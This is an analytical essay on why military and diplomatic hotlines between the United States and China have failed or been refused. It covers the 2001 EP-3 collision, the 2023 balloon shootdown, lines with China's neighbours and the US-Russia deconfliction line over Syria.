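| About 10 a.m. | About 9 p.m. | The State Department starts calling in officials |
| About 10:15 a.m. | About 9:15 p.m. | President Bush hears the news at Camp David |
| Rest of the day | Overnight | The embassy calls the foreign ministry without success |
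| 3 p.m. | Sunday 3 a.m. | US Pacific Command posts a statement on its website |
| About 9 p.m. | About 9 a.m. | The foreign ministry summons the ambassador |
| About 10 p.m. | About 10 a.m. | China announces the collision |
| Monday, about 3 a.m. | About 3 p.m. | The head of Pacific Command holds a press conference in Hawaii |

The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral and pilot who had headed Pacific Command. He was out with his wife and friends after Sunday worship when the embassy called him. The embassy had heard about the collision from Pacific Command, not from the Chinese. Prueher tried to call the foreign ministry, which was not accepting calls, and reported this to Secretary of State Colin Powell.

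On 2 April Bush said that Washington had been in contact with the Chinese government since Saturday night and that the embassy had been assured the crew were safe, according to USINFO's *Transcript* (2001). Somebody on the Chinese side had therefore passed on the most urgent fact, but the Americans could not find anyone who would discuss what would happen next.

Chinese forces on Hainan began searching for Wang within an hour of the collision. Tang learned of the collision while changing planes in Nice after a conference in Chile, when China's ambassador to France hurried into the airport lounge with the news. It was afternoon in Nice, so at least nine hours had passed since the collision.

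When Prueher reached the ministry that night, Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong told him that the Americans had invaded Chinese airspace, rammed a Chinese plane and landed without permission. Zhou demanded an apology and reparations. Prueher disagreed with every point. China made its public announcement at about the same time, which suggests that the ministry called him once it had a position to deliver.

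In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026), Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, says the Chinese took three days to respond, but Prueher and Tang both put the first meeting on the Sunday. Moriarty is probably thinking of the first meeting with Tang himself, on 4 April, because he describes Tang staring at the ceiling while Prueher used his hands to show how the planes must have moved.

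### Calls to the top

Powell had more trouble than Prueher. He tried to reach Qian Qichen, the vice premier in charge of foreign policy, who had visited the White House ten days earlier, but Qian would not come to the phone. Dennis Wilder, who led the CIA's analysis of China, recalls the White House's frustration that Jiang Zemin and the foreign and defence ministers would not take calls either. Powell's deputy, Richard Armitage, said soon afterwards that in very difficult cases "it is sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone".

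Other governments had more success in person. On Tuesday 3 April, the Australian foreign minister raised the case with General Zhang Wannian, one of China's most senior officers, who was visiting Canberra. Zhang reportedly promised that American officials would be able to see the crew. He was probably repeating an earlier decision, since Beijing had told Prueher the day before that a visit might be possible late on Tuesday. But he did discuss the matter with a foreign minister, which nobody of his rank would do with Powell.

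Washington and Beijing had one dedicated link, the presidential line opened in 1998. According to the Newsweek report in Digital Journal, Bush and his aides discussed on the first night whether to use it and thought a call would be premature. They expected China to treat the collision as an accident and resolve it within a day or so.

A White House briefing partly supports the report. According to USINFO's *Excerpts* (2001), a senior official told reporters on 12 April that Bush had asked whether he should call Jiang and that his advisers had agreed he should not. The official said that Chinese leaders were not returning Powell's calls and that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had warned that "you only play that card once". The official added that a call from the president would have raised tensions before anyone knew what might settle the matter. This account covers the days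 before Americans had seen the crew, so the advisers may have discussed a call twice, rejecting it first because it seemed unnecessary and then because it might fail.

This conflicts with a 2021 report in The Wire China, which cited Bush's memoir as saying that he tried about twelve times to reach Jiang. The White House had a motive in April 2001 to hide a dozen rebuffs, but the briefing took place on the day the crew came home, and the official volunteered details that Bush could easily have later confused with Powell's efforts. Bush may also have started calling later in the crisis, after Jiang had left for Latin America. None of these accounts describes anyone trying the 1998 line, so the evidence does not support calling it a hotline that failed. The best-supported explanation is that the Americans chose not to use it at first.

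Their caution made sense if the purpose of a call was to ask Jiang to release the crew. Bush had telephoned many leaders since taking office in January, but not Jiang, and Tang writes that calls between leaders were still very rare. A factual message, like Johnson's about the *Liberty* in 1967, would have risked less. But there was less need for one, because the EP-3 had already landed when Bush heard about the collision.

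In the second week, Bush telephoned the leaders of Britain, Canada, Brazil and France, rather than China's leader, and asked them to speak privately with Beijing.

### Why nobody answered

The simplest explanation for the delay is that the collision happened on a Sunday. American officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours*, 2001) that the Chinese bureaucracy essentially shut on Sundays, and that Prueher needed almost half a day to find anyone to talk to. The diplomats in ADST's oral history add that nobody was at the ministry, that the leaders were away planting trees, and that China had no crisis centre open around the clock. This accounts well for the delay on Sunday morning, but not for why Qian and others were still avoiding Powell on working days.

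Several participants blame a system in which nobody could speak until the leadership had decided what to say. Prueher thought Chinese officials wanted "a pretty good game plan" before talking to anyone. Tang's account fits this. By the time he returned to Beijing on 3 April, the party leadership had issued instructions on the general approach and the tactics. Moriarty had seen the same pattern in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

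The best evidence comes from Admiral Dennis Blair, who had spoken up for the Soviet naval reviews in 1981 and headed Pacific Command at the time of the collision. At a seminar on the collision in Beijing some years later, Chinese participants confirmed to him that their side had not known what to do, and they proudly presented a new crisis management system. They had an interest in making the old arrangements look bad, but the admission was also an embarrassing one to make to an American admiral.

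Blair learned at the same seminar that Beijing had received five conflicting reports from Hainan, including ones from the navy, the army commander, the senior party official and the governor. Officials needed time to work out what had happened. Ted Gong, an American consular officer sent to Hainan, could speak to top officials in Washington almost at once, but the local officials he met said they had no telephone line to Beijing and did not know what it was doing.

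Some Americans even suspected that the military had lied to the civilian leaders. Moriarty recalls that when Prueher explained why the Chinese version was physically impossible, the diplomats facing him looked shocked, while a group Moriarty took for soldiers stared straight ahead. His account depends on his reading of their faces and his guess about their jobs, which he based on haircuts and leather jackets. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the military was in charge, because Jiang and the foreign ministry set the position and the generals followed it. Beijing also knew about the dangerous flying, since Washington had formally protested about it on 28 December 2000. Conflicting reports probably slowed the decision, but it is harder to show that the military deceived the civilian leaders.

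Critics also blamed the Americans for speaking publicly too soon. Tang complains that Pacific Command's first statement demanded the return of the plane and crew but did not mention the missing pilot. In Time's *Regret May Not Be Good Enough*, J. Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to Beijing, criticised Bush for warning of damage to relations before he knew what damage he might be doing.

The American public statements could not have caused the first silence, because the embassy had been calling for hours before the website statement appeared. Blair's press conference (Scoop, *US Navy Admiral Describes Aircraft Incident*, 2001) came after Zhou had accused the Americans of ramming the fighter, and Bush first spoke in public a day after that. The statements may well have made the next few days harder. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that by concentrating on their own crew they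 had set the wrong tone with a country that had lost a pilot.

Most of the silence was therefore because officials had to agree on a position first, and the weekend and the conflicting reports delayed that agreement. A dedicated telephone line would have helped little, because an official at the other end would still have needed permission to say anything beyond "the crew are safe".

### Which steps failed

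Two of the six steps for a useful warning were completed within the first hours. Both militaries noticed the collision almost at once, and the Americans sent messages promptly. But the American embassy got no proper answer for about twelve hours, and Powell got no answer by telephone for days.

The next difficulty was getting a message to someone with authority. Zhou could receive and make protests, but he could not release anyone. When Prueher first became ambassador, an aide to Jiang had warned him that the foreign ministry would not always present his views as he wanted the president to hear them, and had named two people who could. Prueher called them the capillaries, as opposed to the main arteries. He had drunk tea with both long before the collision, and he turned to them during the talks when he thought his words were not getting through.

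An earlier warning may have failed at the same point. American officers counted 44 Chinese interceptions from December 2000 onwards, six of them within 30 feet. A few weeks before the collision, Blair had the American defence attaché, Neal Sealock, tell the Chinese military that somebody was going to get hurt. Sealock's office delivered the message, but Blair never found out whether it went beyond the officers at the meeting. Tang writes that Chinese officials had also protested repeatedly about the growing number of surveillance flights, and that the Americans had ignored them.

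Neither side believed the other's account of the collision, and they never resolved the dispute. But the Americans inferred more important things about China's intentions from what they could observe, without anyone in Beijing telling them. Blair told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilot had not been following an order, since there were no other signs of a planned confrontation. Wilder's analysts noticed that Chinese censors were deleting calls to attack American buildings. When Jiang left on a long tour of Latin America on 4 April, they concluded that he did not want a crisis.

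Acting on the message took longest, mainly because China had chosen to make the Americans wait. Sealock first saw the crew around midnight on 3 April, more than 60 hours after the landing, for 40 minutes with Chinese officials in the room. The next day Tang told Prueher that China would release the crew only after an apology, and Prueher refused to give one, according to USINFO (2001). By then China's position was quite clear. Better communications might have saved half a day and some bad temper at the start, but China would still have demanded an apology.

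### The ambassador's letter

The talks began to progress when the Americans stopped arguing about who had hit whom. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China specialist who had worked in the Clinton White House, was in Beijing and told Prueher that the Chinese would never admit fault. Prueher suggested to Powell that they simply call the incident a collision, and Powell agreed. On 4 April Powell publicly expressed regret for the pilot's death and wrote privately to Qian. Bush expressed regret the following day.

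Jiang helped from Chile, where he remarked that people who bump into each other in the street normally say "excuse me". The CIA told Bush that this meant Jiang could accept something short of a formal apology.

Prueher and Zhou held eleven rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April. Tang's memoir follows six American drafts of a letter:

- **5 April.** The first draft expressed only concern for the lost pilot, and China rejected it.
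- **6 April.** The second added regret to Wang's family and comrades but said that the United States could not apologise. China returned it. The Americans described the third, sent that evening, as final and approved by Bush.
- **7 April.** China asked for more anyway. The fourth draft went further but wanted the plane out of China by 7 May, a condition the Chinese refused.
- **8 April.** The fifth dropped that deadline and said "very sorry". A sixth made small changes of wording.

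American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the necessary language was ready by Friday 6 April and that they made only minor changes afterwards. Tang's dates suggest that they conceded more than that over the weekend. The White House briefing in USINFO fits Tang's account, since the official said that Bush approved "sorry" on Thursday and that "very" was added later, while Bush was at Camp David.

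Prueher delivered the letter to Tang at 5:30 p.m. on 11 April. In it, the United States expressed "sincere regret" over the missing pilot and aircraft. It said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death, and "very sorry" that the EP-3 had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. The United States did not say who had caused the collision. It also avoided the dispute over the distress calls, because the plane could have landed without clearance even if the crew had asked for it and the Chinese had not heard them.

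China had been demanding a formal apology (*daoqian*). Tang had veteran translators prepare the Chinese version, and they used *qianyi*, which can mean regret or apology. They advised him that "sorry" between governments was certainly an apology. *The EP-3 Standoff and Diplomatic Resolution (2001)* (Elleman, 2019) reports that the American embassy made its own translation. Beijing could therefore announce that it had forced an apology, while Bush told Americans that their crew had done nothing wrong.

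The ambiguous signature also allowed Americans to read the letter as coming from an embassy and Chinese officials to read it as coming from the White House. Neither Bush nor Powell signed it, and Powell joked that they could blame it on "that stupid ambassador". But Tang writes that Prueher also brought a note from Powell saying that he was acting with the president's authority.

In 2001 the two governments needed texts that differed slightly, which a telephone call could not easily have provided. If Bush had spoken to Jiang, he would have had to say "sorry" or avoid saying it, and an interpreter would have had to choose one Chinese word on the spot. Either leader could then have told the press what he had heard. The Washington–Moscow hotline carried written messages, but it gave both sides the same text. On paper, each government could test every phrase on its own lawyers and public before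 agreeing to anything.

The crew flew out of Hainan on the morning of 12 April in a chartered airliner. The ambiguity that secured their release left the dispute over surveillance flights unresolved. Tang demanded an end to the flights when he accepted the letter, but the Americans resumed them on 7 May.

### What the MMCA contributed

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement played no part in the first days because it provided for meetings, not urgent calls. It came up on 4 April, when Armitage sent the Chinese a private letter suggesting ways to end the standoff. One was to revive what Newsweek called an "obscure and largely moribund" commission on maritime accidents and have it investigate the collision. The next day, the Pentagon said publicly that the agreement might provide a basis for talks.

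The American negotiators needed something to offer China besides an apology, so in his letter the US ambassador promised a meeting on 18 April to discuss the cause of the collision, ways to avoid another and the return of the plane. The Americans also acknowledged that China intended to bring up American surveillance flights at the meeting.

But Beijing then declined to hold the meeting under the MMCA. It ruled out talks between the two militaries and put the foreign ministry in charge of its side, while a Pentagon official led the American delegation. Tang saw the collision as a political and diplomatic matter and thought it was a mistake to treat it as a technical one. A review by pilots and naval officers would have treated it as technical, and would have had to examine how Wang was flying. The two days of talks in Beijing produced no agreement on returning the plane.

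Prueher believes that China would have let the EP-3 fly home at the end of May if Rumsfeld's envoy had not tried to dictate terms. Tang says instead that China refused because flying it out after the Americans had resumed their patrols would have looked as if nothing had happened. Technicians cut the plane up, and a Russian cargo plane carried the last of it away on 3 July. China billed the United States about a million dollars, including the cost of detaining the crew. The Pentagon offered $34,567, which China refused.

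## Refused calls and the 2023 balloon

Washington got a direct line to the Chinese defence ministry seven years after the EP-3 collision. President Bush raised the idea with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, Patterson reported, and the two ministries signed an agreement the following February. Officials said then that the line was for "instant contact" between defence and military leaders, "especially in emergencies", according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008). US defence secretary Robert Gates made the first call on 9 April 2008. He congratulated General Liang Guanglie on becoming defence minister, and they talked briefly about avoiding miscalculation, according to Baker's *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

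The link's best-known failure came on 4 February 2023. Just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, General Wei Fenghe. China received the request and refused it, though people often describe this as an unanswered call.

### How a call is arranged

The link has encrypted circuits for voice and video, but neither minister can call the other directly. One ministry must first send the other a written proposal. According to the annex that the ministries added in 2015, published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, the proposal includes the names and titles of the caller and the person wanted, the reason for the call, a date and time, an alternative date and time, and a choice of voice, video or an ordinary unsecured line. The other ministry answers yes or no in writing. Both sides should try to complete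 an agreed call within 48 hours of the proposal.

A call normally requires 48 hours' notice, and the reply is due within 24 hours, though news reports often say China has 48 hours to respond. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* points out that nothing in the 2008 agreement stops the two governments from ignoring this procedure and talking at once. But skipping the notice in a crisis saves little time if the other ministry has not decided whether to talk. Somebody there must still take the stated reason for the call to the leadership, choose who will speak and settle what that person may say.

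The ministries are also supposed to discuss every proposed call at their yearly policy talks. They held none between September 2021 and January 2024, according to DOD News (2024), so they had no regular meeting at which to discuss the refusal for eleven months after it happened.

Kristen Gunness of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was advising the head of the US Navy in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded the surveillance ship Impeccable. "No one answered. It just rang," Gunness recalled in the Fortune article a few days after the shootdown, where the quote could easily be mistaken for a description of Austin's call. In 2009 the two militaries did talk, about 24 hours later. The link was then less than a year old, and the ministries had not yet written the annex.

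In 2023 the Pentagon requested a call with Chinese Defense Minister Wei Fenghe, and the Chinese ministry declined. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the call "went unanswered" but also that Wei had declined to take it.

David Sedney, a former Pentagon official who negotiated the link, described a different failure to Fortune. Chinese staff answered American test calls and said thank you when Americans called with greetings on a Chinese holiday. If the subject was more sensitive, they promised to check and call back once their leaders were ready to talk. "Nothing would happen," Sedney said. The staff were at their posts but had no permission to discuss such subjects. Longer shifts might have helped in 2009, if the room really was empty, but would not have helped with Sedney's calls or Austin's.

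### The balloon

The dates below come from the Inquirer's *China declined US request for call between defense chiefs after balloon shootdown*, Fortune (2023), and the two governments' statements.

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 January | The balloon enters US airspace |
| 1 February | After its discovery, officials begin to reconsider Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing |
| 3 February | China says it is a civilian airship; Washington postpones the trip; Blinken and the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi talk by telephone |
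| 4 February | An F-22 shoots the balloon down; Austin's office requests a call with Wei |
| 7 February | The Pentagon discloses the refusal; the Chinese embassy protests in Washington |
| 9 February | China's defence ministry gives its reason |

The first American questions went through diplomats. According to Chen's *A Crisis in Communication* (2023), senior American officials initially got no reply from their Chinese counterparts, and information then came slowly. Chen thinks Beijing assumed that the balloon was not a big issue. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave a more favourable account in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Annoucement of the Postponement* (2023), saying that Beijing had checked the facts and passed them on, and that westerly winds had carried a weather airship with limited steering off course. In his call with Blinken, Wang Yi rejected "any groundless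 speculation or hype", according to China Daily's *Wang Yi blasts airship hype in phone talk with Blinken* (2023).

American officials did not believe China's claim that it was a weather balloon. They said China had flown at least four earlier balloons into American airspace and was using this one to watch sensitive sites, including nuclear missile silos in Montana. The two governments had exchanged high-level messages before the shootdown, but these failed at the fifth of the six steps because Washington did not believe them.

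Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defense for the region, told senators that the Pentagon had asked for the call "immediately after taking action" (*Statement by Ely S. Ratner*, 2023). This timing probably made China less likely to accept. While the balloon was still flying, the two ministers could have discussed what it carried, whether China could steer it and where it might come down. Afterward, Austin could offer Wei little except a justification for shooting it down.

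Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, gave the official reason for refusing the call on 9 February. He said the United States had attacked a civilian airship and so had failed to establish the "required atmosphere" for talks between the two militaries (Jiang, 2023, *China rejects US' phone call proposal*). He added that China reserved the right to use necessary means in similar situations. Tan did not object to the form of the request or the person it named.

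Beijing had given that kind of reason before. In May 2021 Pentagon officials said China's top military officer had left three approaches from Austin's office unanswered. The state-run Global Times then quoted a Chinese source who said Beijing had offered a conversation with the defence minister, and that Austin had breached protocol by asking for a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission instead. The commission is the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, and its vice chairmen rank above the defence minister. Cooper's *China isn't ready to pick up phone after balloon incident* describes the dispute.

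### What stayed open

Diplomats kept talking after the refusal. The Chinese embassy told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its chargé d'affaires had made "stern representations" to senior State Department and White House officials on 7 February. Beijing was therefore willing to discuss the shootdown with Americans, but not in a call between defence ministers.

China's cover story may help explain the distinction. China insisted that the airship was civilian and that nobody should treat it as a military matter. General Wei would have undercut this claim by taking a call about it. Tan did not give this as a reason, though he called the airship civilian each time he mentioned it in his statement.

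Washington had also closed a channel when it postponed Blinken's visit over the balloon. Officials had planned the visit to steady relations. It was not a crisis line, and the administration kept talking to Beijing by other routes. But both governments were cancelling conversations that week partly to show how seriously they took the offence.

China had already suspended most military talks in August 2022, and the balloon prolonged the break. Wei left office soon afterwards. The United States had sanctioned his successor, General Li Shangfu, over earlier weapons purchases, and China said Li would not talk to Austin while the sanctions lasted. American officials disputed this reasoning. Robertson (2024) reports in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* that the two men only shook hands at a conference in Singapore in 2023. Ratner said later that year that Beijing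 had also declined invitations to speak with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others, as Wang reported for the South China Morning Post.

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to restore military contacts. The two countries' highest-ranking officers held a video call in December, which the Chinese side called "positive and constructive", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*. Policy talks followed in January 2024 and maritime talks in early April. On 16 April Austin spoke to Admiral Dong Jun, his first conversation with a Chinese defence minister since he met Wei in November 2022. By then, Li's removal had ended the sanctions dispute. An American official said that Beijing had asked for nothing in return for the exchanges.

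### Why Beijing refuses

Ratner told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China used its military channels as a blunt way of sending messages, closing them to show displeasure and reopening them to show pleasure. Some Chinese scholars agree that the silence is deliberate. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure", in a passage translated in China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. Wang adds that the aim is to prevent accidental escalation, presumably because a nervous opponent will be more careful.

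Tan's statement fits this explanation well, since he gave an American offence as the reason for the refusal. The delay after the EP-3 collision fits less well. China Brief applies Wang's argument to it, but Chinese participants later told Admiral Blair that their side had not known what to do. Officials can present confusion as resolve afterwards, and outsiders can mistake silence caused by indecision for a deliberate refusal.

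Another explanation is the "seatbelts for speeders" argument, the fear that safety measures encourage risky patrols. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says Chinese leaders fear that effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations", particularly surveillance flights close to China. Hu Bo writes that for great powers in a crisis "preventing maritime incidents is only one aspect", and that they also want to limit the adversary with little effort and keep their own forces free to act.

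The United States can reply that its patrols take place whether or not China answers the phone, so refusing calls makes each patrol more dangerous without reducing their number. Ratner called the lack of crisis communication "really dangerous". But if China refuses calls to discourage patrols, that danger is part of its calculation, because a government that worries about a collision may keep its aircraft further away. Neither side can easily prove its case, since nobody knows how many flights Washington would order if it trusted the line more.

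The argument that talks would encourage American patrols explains an earlier refusal better than it explains the one over the balloon. Some weeks before, a Chinese J-11 fighter had flown within 20 feet of an American RC-135 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, and Austin had tried without success to talk to Wei about that too. Discussing safe distances would have implied that the RC-135 flights could continue. The balloon was a Chinese craft over American territory, so there was no American patrol to encourage. A broader form of the argument still applies, because Chinese leaders suspect that Washington uses hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation, and they saw the shootdown as a provocation.

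A Chinese military textbook, the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, lends some support to Green's view that Beijing wants Americans to be anxious. Its chapter on crises advises commanders to "carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release". In *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer*, Morris and Marcrum (2022) conclude from this and similar passages that China's military treats crisis communication as part of a campaign to stall, manipulate and perhaps coerce. Morris handled China policy at the Pentagon from 2019 to 2021, and Marcrum was an Army colonel.

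This reading stretches the text rather far. The same chapter includes an instruction for commanders to provide necessary information, and few armed forces would tell an opponent everything in a crisis. A more worrying passage contains advice that the military should consider limited combat to prevent a larger war if deterrence fails. A commander following that advice might prefer that the Americans not know how far he meant to go. But the balloon incident is a poor example of deliberate uncertainty, because China announced its view of the shootdown, protested through its embassy and published its reason for refusing the call.

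Morris and Marcrum also argue that senior Chinese officers may not speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until the party's civilian leaders have approved what they will say. Freeman and McFarland add that junior officials who deal with a foreign government on their own could face charges of foreign influence. Sedney's account of staff who always had to check is the best direct evidence for this. An American general may also need permission to make a promise, but can usually take a call and listen.

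This explains silence and delay much better than it explains a refusal. The leadership had plainly agreed on a position by 9 February, because Tan was reading it out. It could have authorised Wei to say the same words to Austin directly. A rule against speaking first probably delayed China's diplomats by some hours when the balloon appeared, and may have slowed the reply to Austin, but it did not require China to refuse the call.

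Some Chinese analysts expect little from hotlines. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of the Chinese military's National Defense University write that such measures "cannot ensure timely resolution of problems" or remove the deeper conflicts between the two sides. Yet Hu Bo, who sees crises partly as a contest, has proposed a line between regional commanders, and the scholar Liu Mei one between the coast guards. Chinese analysts who doubt America's reasons for wanting a hotline do not always oppose having one.

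### Calls that China took

General Milley reached his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, twice when Li might have been expected to refuse. The first call came in the autumn of 2020, when relations were very bad. The two governments had traded accusations over Covid-19, China had expelled American journalists and Washington had closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. The second came in January 2021, after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, and lasted more than an hour. Milley assured Li that the American government was stable and would not launch a pre-emptive attack on China.

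Displeasure therefore cannot be enough to cause a refusal, and neither can the party's control of the military, since the same system let Li talk to Milley. In 2020 unofficial contacts had already conveyed China's fears to Washington, so Chinese leaders had presumably discussed the danger before Milley called. In both of his calls, Milley offered information that Chinese leaders badly wanted and could not get themselves. Austin's call in 2023 offered an explanation of an event that Chinese officials had already seen on the news.

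Chen concludes that Washington should save the link for true emergencies, so that Beijing stops seeing it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". This conflicts with the 2015 annex, under which the ministries are meant to improve regular use of the link. But Sedney's experience suggests that routine calls do not make a difficult one any more welcome. Chen's advice would also be hard to follow because the two governments disagree about what counts as an emergency, and many Americans thought a foreign balloon over missile silos was one.

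China Brief concludes from this pattern that silence from Beijing means its leaders see no immediate threat of escalation, and that an answer means they are worried. This rule fits both of Milley's calls and the balloon. Relying on it in a worse crisis would be reckless, because leaders who are frightened but divided may also say nothing for a day. An American commander who mistook their silence for calm could go ahead with the operation that alarmed them.

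### Lines with China's neighbours

In August 2023 Chinese coast guard ships fired water cannon at Philippine boats taking supplies to an outpost on Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. Philippine officials said they tried for several hours to reach China on a maritime hotline but could not get through. China Brief treats China's silence as deliberate signalling at a time of bad relations. That is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is the silence itself.

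Control of the military is a weaker explanation here, because the foreign ministries had set up the line. Diplomats in Beijing also need approval before they speak, but talking to foreigners is part of their job. A more specific reason may be that the coast guard was doing what its superiors wanted. Anyone in Beijing who answered would have been asked to stop the operation, and would have had to refuse or pass the request to the people who had ordered it.

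Japan and China opened a hotline between their defence ministries in 2023. On 6 December 2025 Japan said that fighters from a Chinese aircraft carrier had aimed their radar at Japanese fighters southeast of Okinawa. Pilots use radar in this way both to search and to prepare a missile shot, so the other crew has seconds to judge what is happening. A call between ministries could have helped only afterwards, by establishing whether a commander had ordered the act and whether it would happen again. The line's role that day is too uncertain to count the incident as another refusal or as a success.

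The strongest evidence that Chinese officers can sometimes speak for themselves comes from the border with India. The two armies have at least six hotlines along the disputed frontier, where their soldiers have clashed several times. Battalion and brigade commanders use the hotlines to settle small quarrels on the spot. China Brief describes these as the only Chinese military lines that work without advance notice.

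The party evidently lets relatively junior officers talk to a rival when it sees a reason to. Chinese and Indian troops face each other at close quarters on land, where a scuffle can quickly draw in more of them. Off its coast, however, China wants American ships and aircraft to leave, and an arrangement that made their encounters with Chinese forces routine would work against that. The comparison suggests that Beijing's view of an encounter matters at least as much as the structure of its armed forces.

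### Changes since 2023

Biden and Xi had also agreed at their 2023 summit that theatre commanders, who command the forces in a region, would talk by telephone. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. American officials had long wanted this contact because the two men command many of the ships and aircraft that meet there. China Brief found no earlier record of China having such a line with any country, though China had recently agreed to connect the same command with Vietnam's navy.

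The improvement was uneven. Two months later Admiral Dong declined to meet Austin, the first such breakdown in a year, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). That December an American defence official said the two militaries were still not discussing the risks in space, cyber and nuclear defence (Defense One, *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues*, 2024). The two governments had set up hotlines for space in 2015 and cybercrime in 2016, so the lack of a line does not explain the absence of those talks.

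In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, announced that he and Dong had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise". The Watch's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025) adds that direct talks had never restarted after 2022, but it also lists several later talks, including Paparo's call. More convincingly, it cites Politico's point that these talks had not produced a dependable crisis link at any level. Freeman and McFarland called Hegseth's announcement a "longstanding ritual" and expected little from it.

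Hegseth's announcement led to at least one further commitment, a promise in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Earlier that month, days before Xi's visit to Washington, people familiar with the talks said that the two sides were discussing better channels, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026).

Officials discussed the subject again on 2 and 3 November in the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. Washington calls the meeting annual, but the group first met in October 2020 and this was only its fourth session. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, according to Newsroom America. Officials at this level can draft a procedure but cannot commit a minister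 to using it. Neither side's account of the meeting mentions anyone signing the memorandum. Asked whether Hegseth and Paparo would soon visit China, the defence ministry's spokesman said only that the two ministries were coordinating their dialogues, Xinhua reported.

Morris and Marcrum had suggested in 2022 that the group begin by discussing what each side means by a "crisis". The balloon incident shows the need for this discussion, because Austin thought he was managing a crisis, while Tan spoke as if the Americans had committed an offence and now wanted a favour. A memorandum could list particular events, such as a collision or a missing aircraft, after which each ministry would take a call whatever the atmosphere. Beijing would then find it harder to cite the atmosphere as a reason to refuse, though it could still do so because the promise would be voluntary.

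Others have proposed changing the equipment. Freeman and McFarland favour a text line, an idea from the risk analyst Christian Ruhl, which would let a duty officer acknowledge a message without replying to it. This might have helped Sedney, whose callers never knew whether anyone had passed on their messages. It would have changed little in February 2023, because the Pentagon proposed the call in writing and China answered. Washington could have written what it wanted Wei to know in the proposal's space for the reason for the call, and Wei would have received the message even though he declined to talk.

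The link has not yet been tested by a collision that killed people on either side. Milley's successful calls concerned fears about American politics, and Paparo and Wu spoke by appointment when there was no crisis. Nobody knows whether Wu would take an unscheduled call an hour after one of his pilots had died, or whether Beijing would let him. The annex allows the Chinese ministry to offer a more junior officer when the person requested is unavailable. A colonel authorised to confirm that a search was under way might be easier to reach than a minister, but neither government has described using this provision in a crisis.

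## Lines between forces in a shooting war

From October 2015 a telephone line connected American and Russian officers who were running separate air wars over Syria. The callers, mostly mid-level duty officers and interpreters, told each other where and when a strike was coming and whose troops were nearby. An air force that ignores a call in a war zone may lose a crew the same afternoon, an immediate risk that ministers don't face when they decline a call, as China's did over the balloon.

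These exchanges carry a risk that rarely arises in peacetime. A warning precise enough to keep the other side's soldiers safe also reveals to their allies where the bombs will fall. Commanders therefore want to give warnings late and with as little detail as they can.

### The line over Syria

At the end of September 2015, a Russian three-star general went to the American defence attaché's office in Baghdad and demanded that the United States stop flying over Syria, according to *Collision Avoidance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Weiss and Ng 2019). Russia was about to start bombing in support of President Bashar al-Assad. An American-led coalition was already bombing the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of eastern Syria, and it continued its flights despite the demand.

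On 20 October the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on air safety. It set rules of conduct for aircrews, named the radio frequencies they should use, and created a communications line on the ground that officers would staff around the clock. Washington agreed to a Russian request to keep the text secret, according to DW's *US and Russia sign 'memo' on Syrian airspace* (2015).

The line ran from Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, where the coalition directed its air war, to the Russian base at Khmeimim, on the Syrian coast. Reuters reporters who visited the American end in August 2017 met two linguists, both native Russian speakers, and learned that the line carried 10 to 12 calls a day (VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*). Major General David Nahom told The Washington Times (2017) that there were 15 to 20 a day by October. The two sides scheduled some calls.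 In others, a Russian officer would announce a strike on a particular place and ask, "do you have any friendlies on the ground there?"

More senior officers had their own contacts. After Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 in November 2015, General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, contacted his Russian counterpart, General Valery Gerasimov, to prevent retaliation. Later, three-star planners in Washington and Moscow also began talking, as did the coalition's commander and the Russian commander in Syria. If the duty officers could not settle a dispute, they could pass it up one rank at a time without involving the leaders' hotline.

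The coalition added a separate cell for ground forces after what its staff called the "talk or fight" call. One night in mid-2017, the Russian commander, Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, telephoned Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend and said he would attack if American troops did not leave al-Tanf, a small base near the Jordanian border, within 48 hours. Through an interpreter, a young airman who happened to be on night duty in Qatar, Townsend asked whether they were going to talk or fight, and Zarudnitsky said he preferred to talk.

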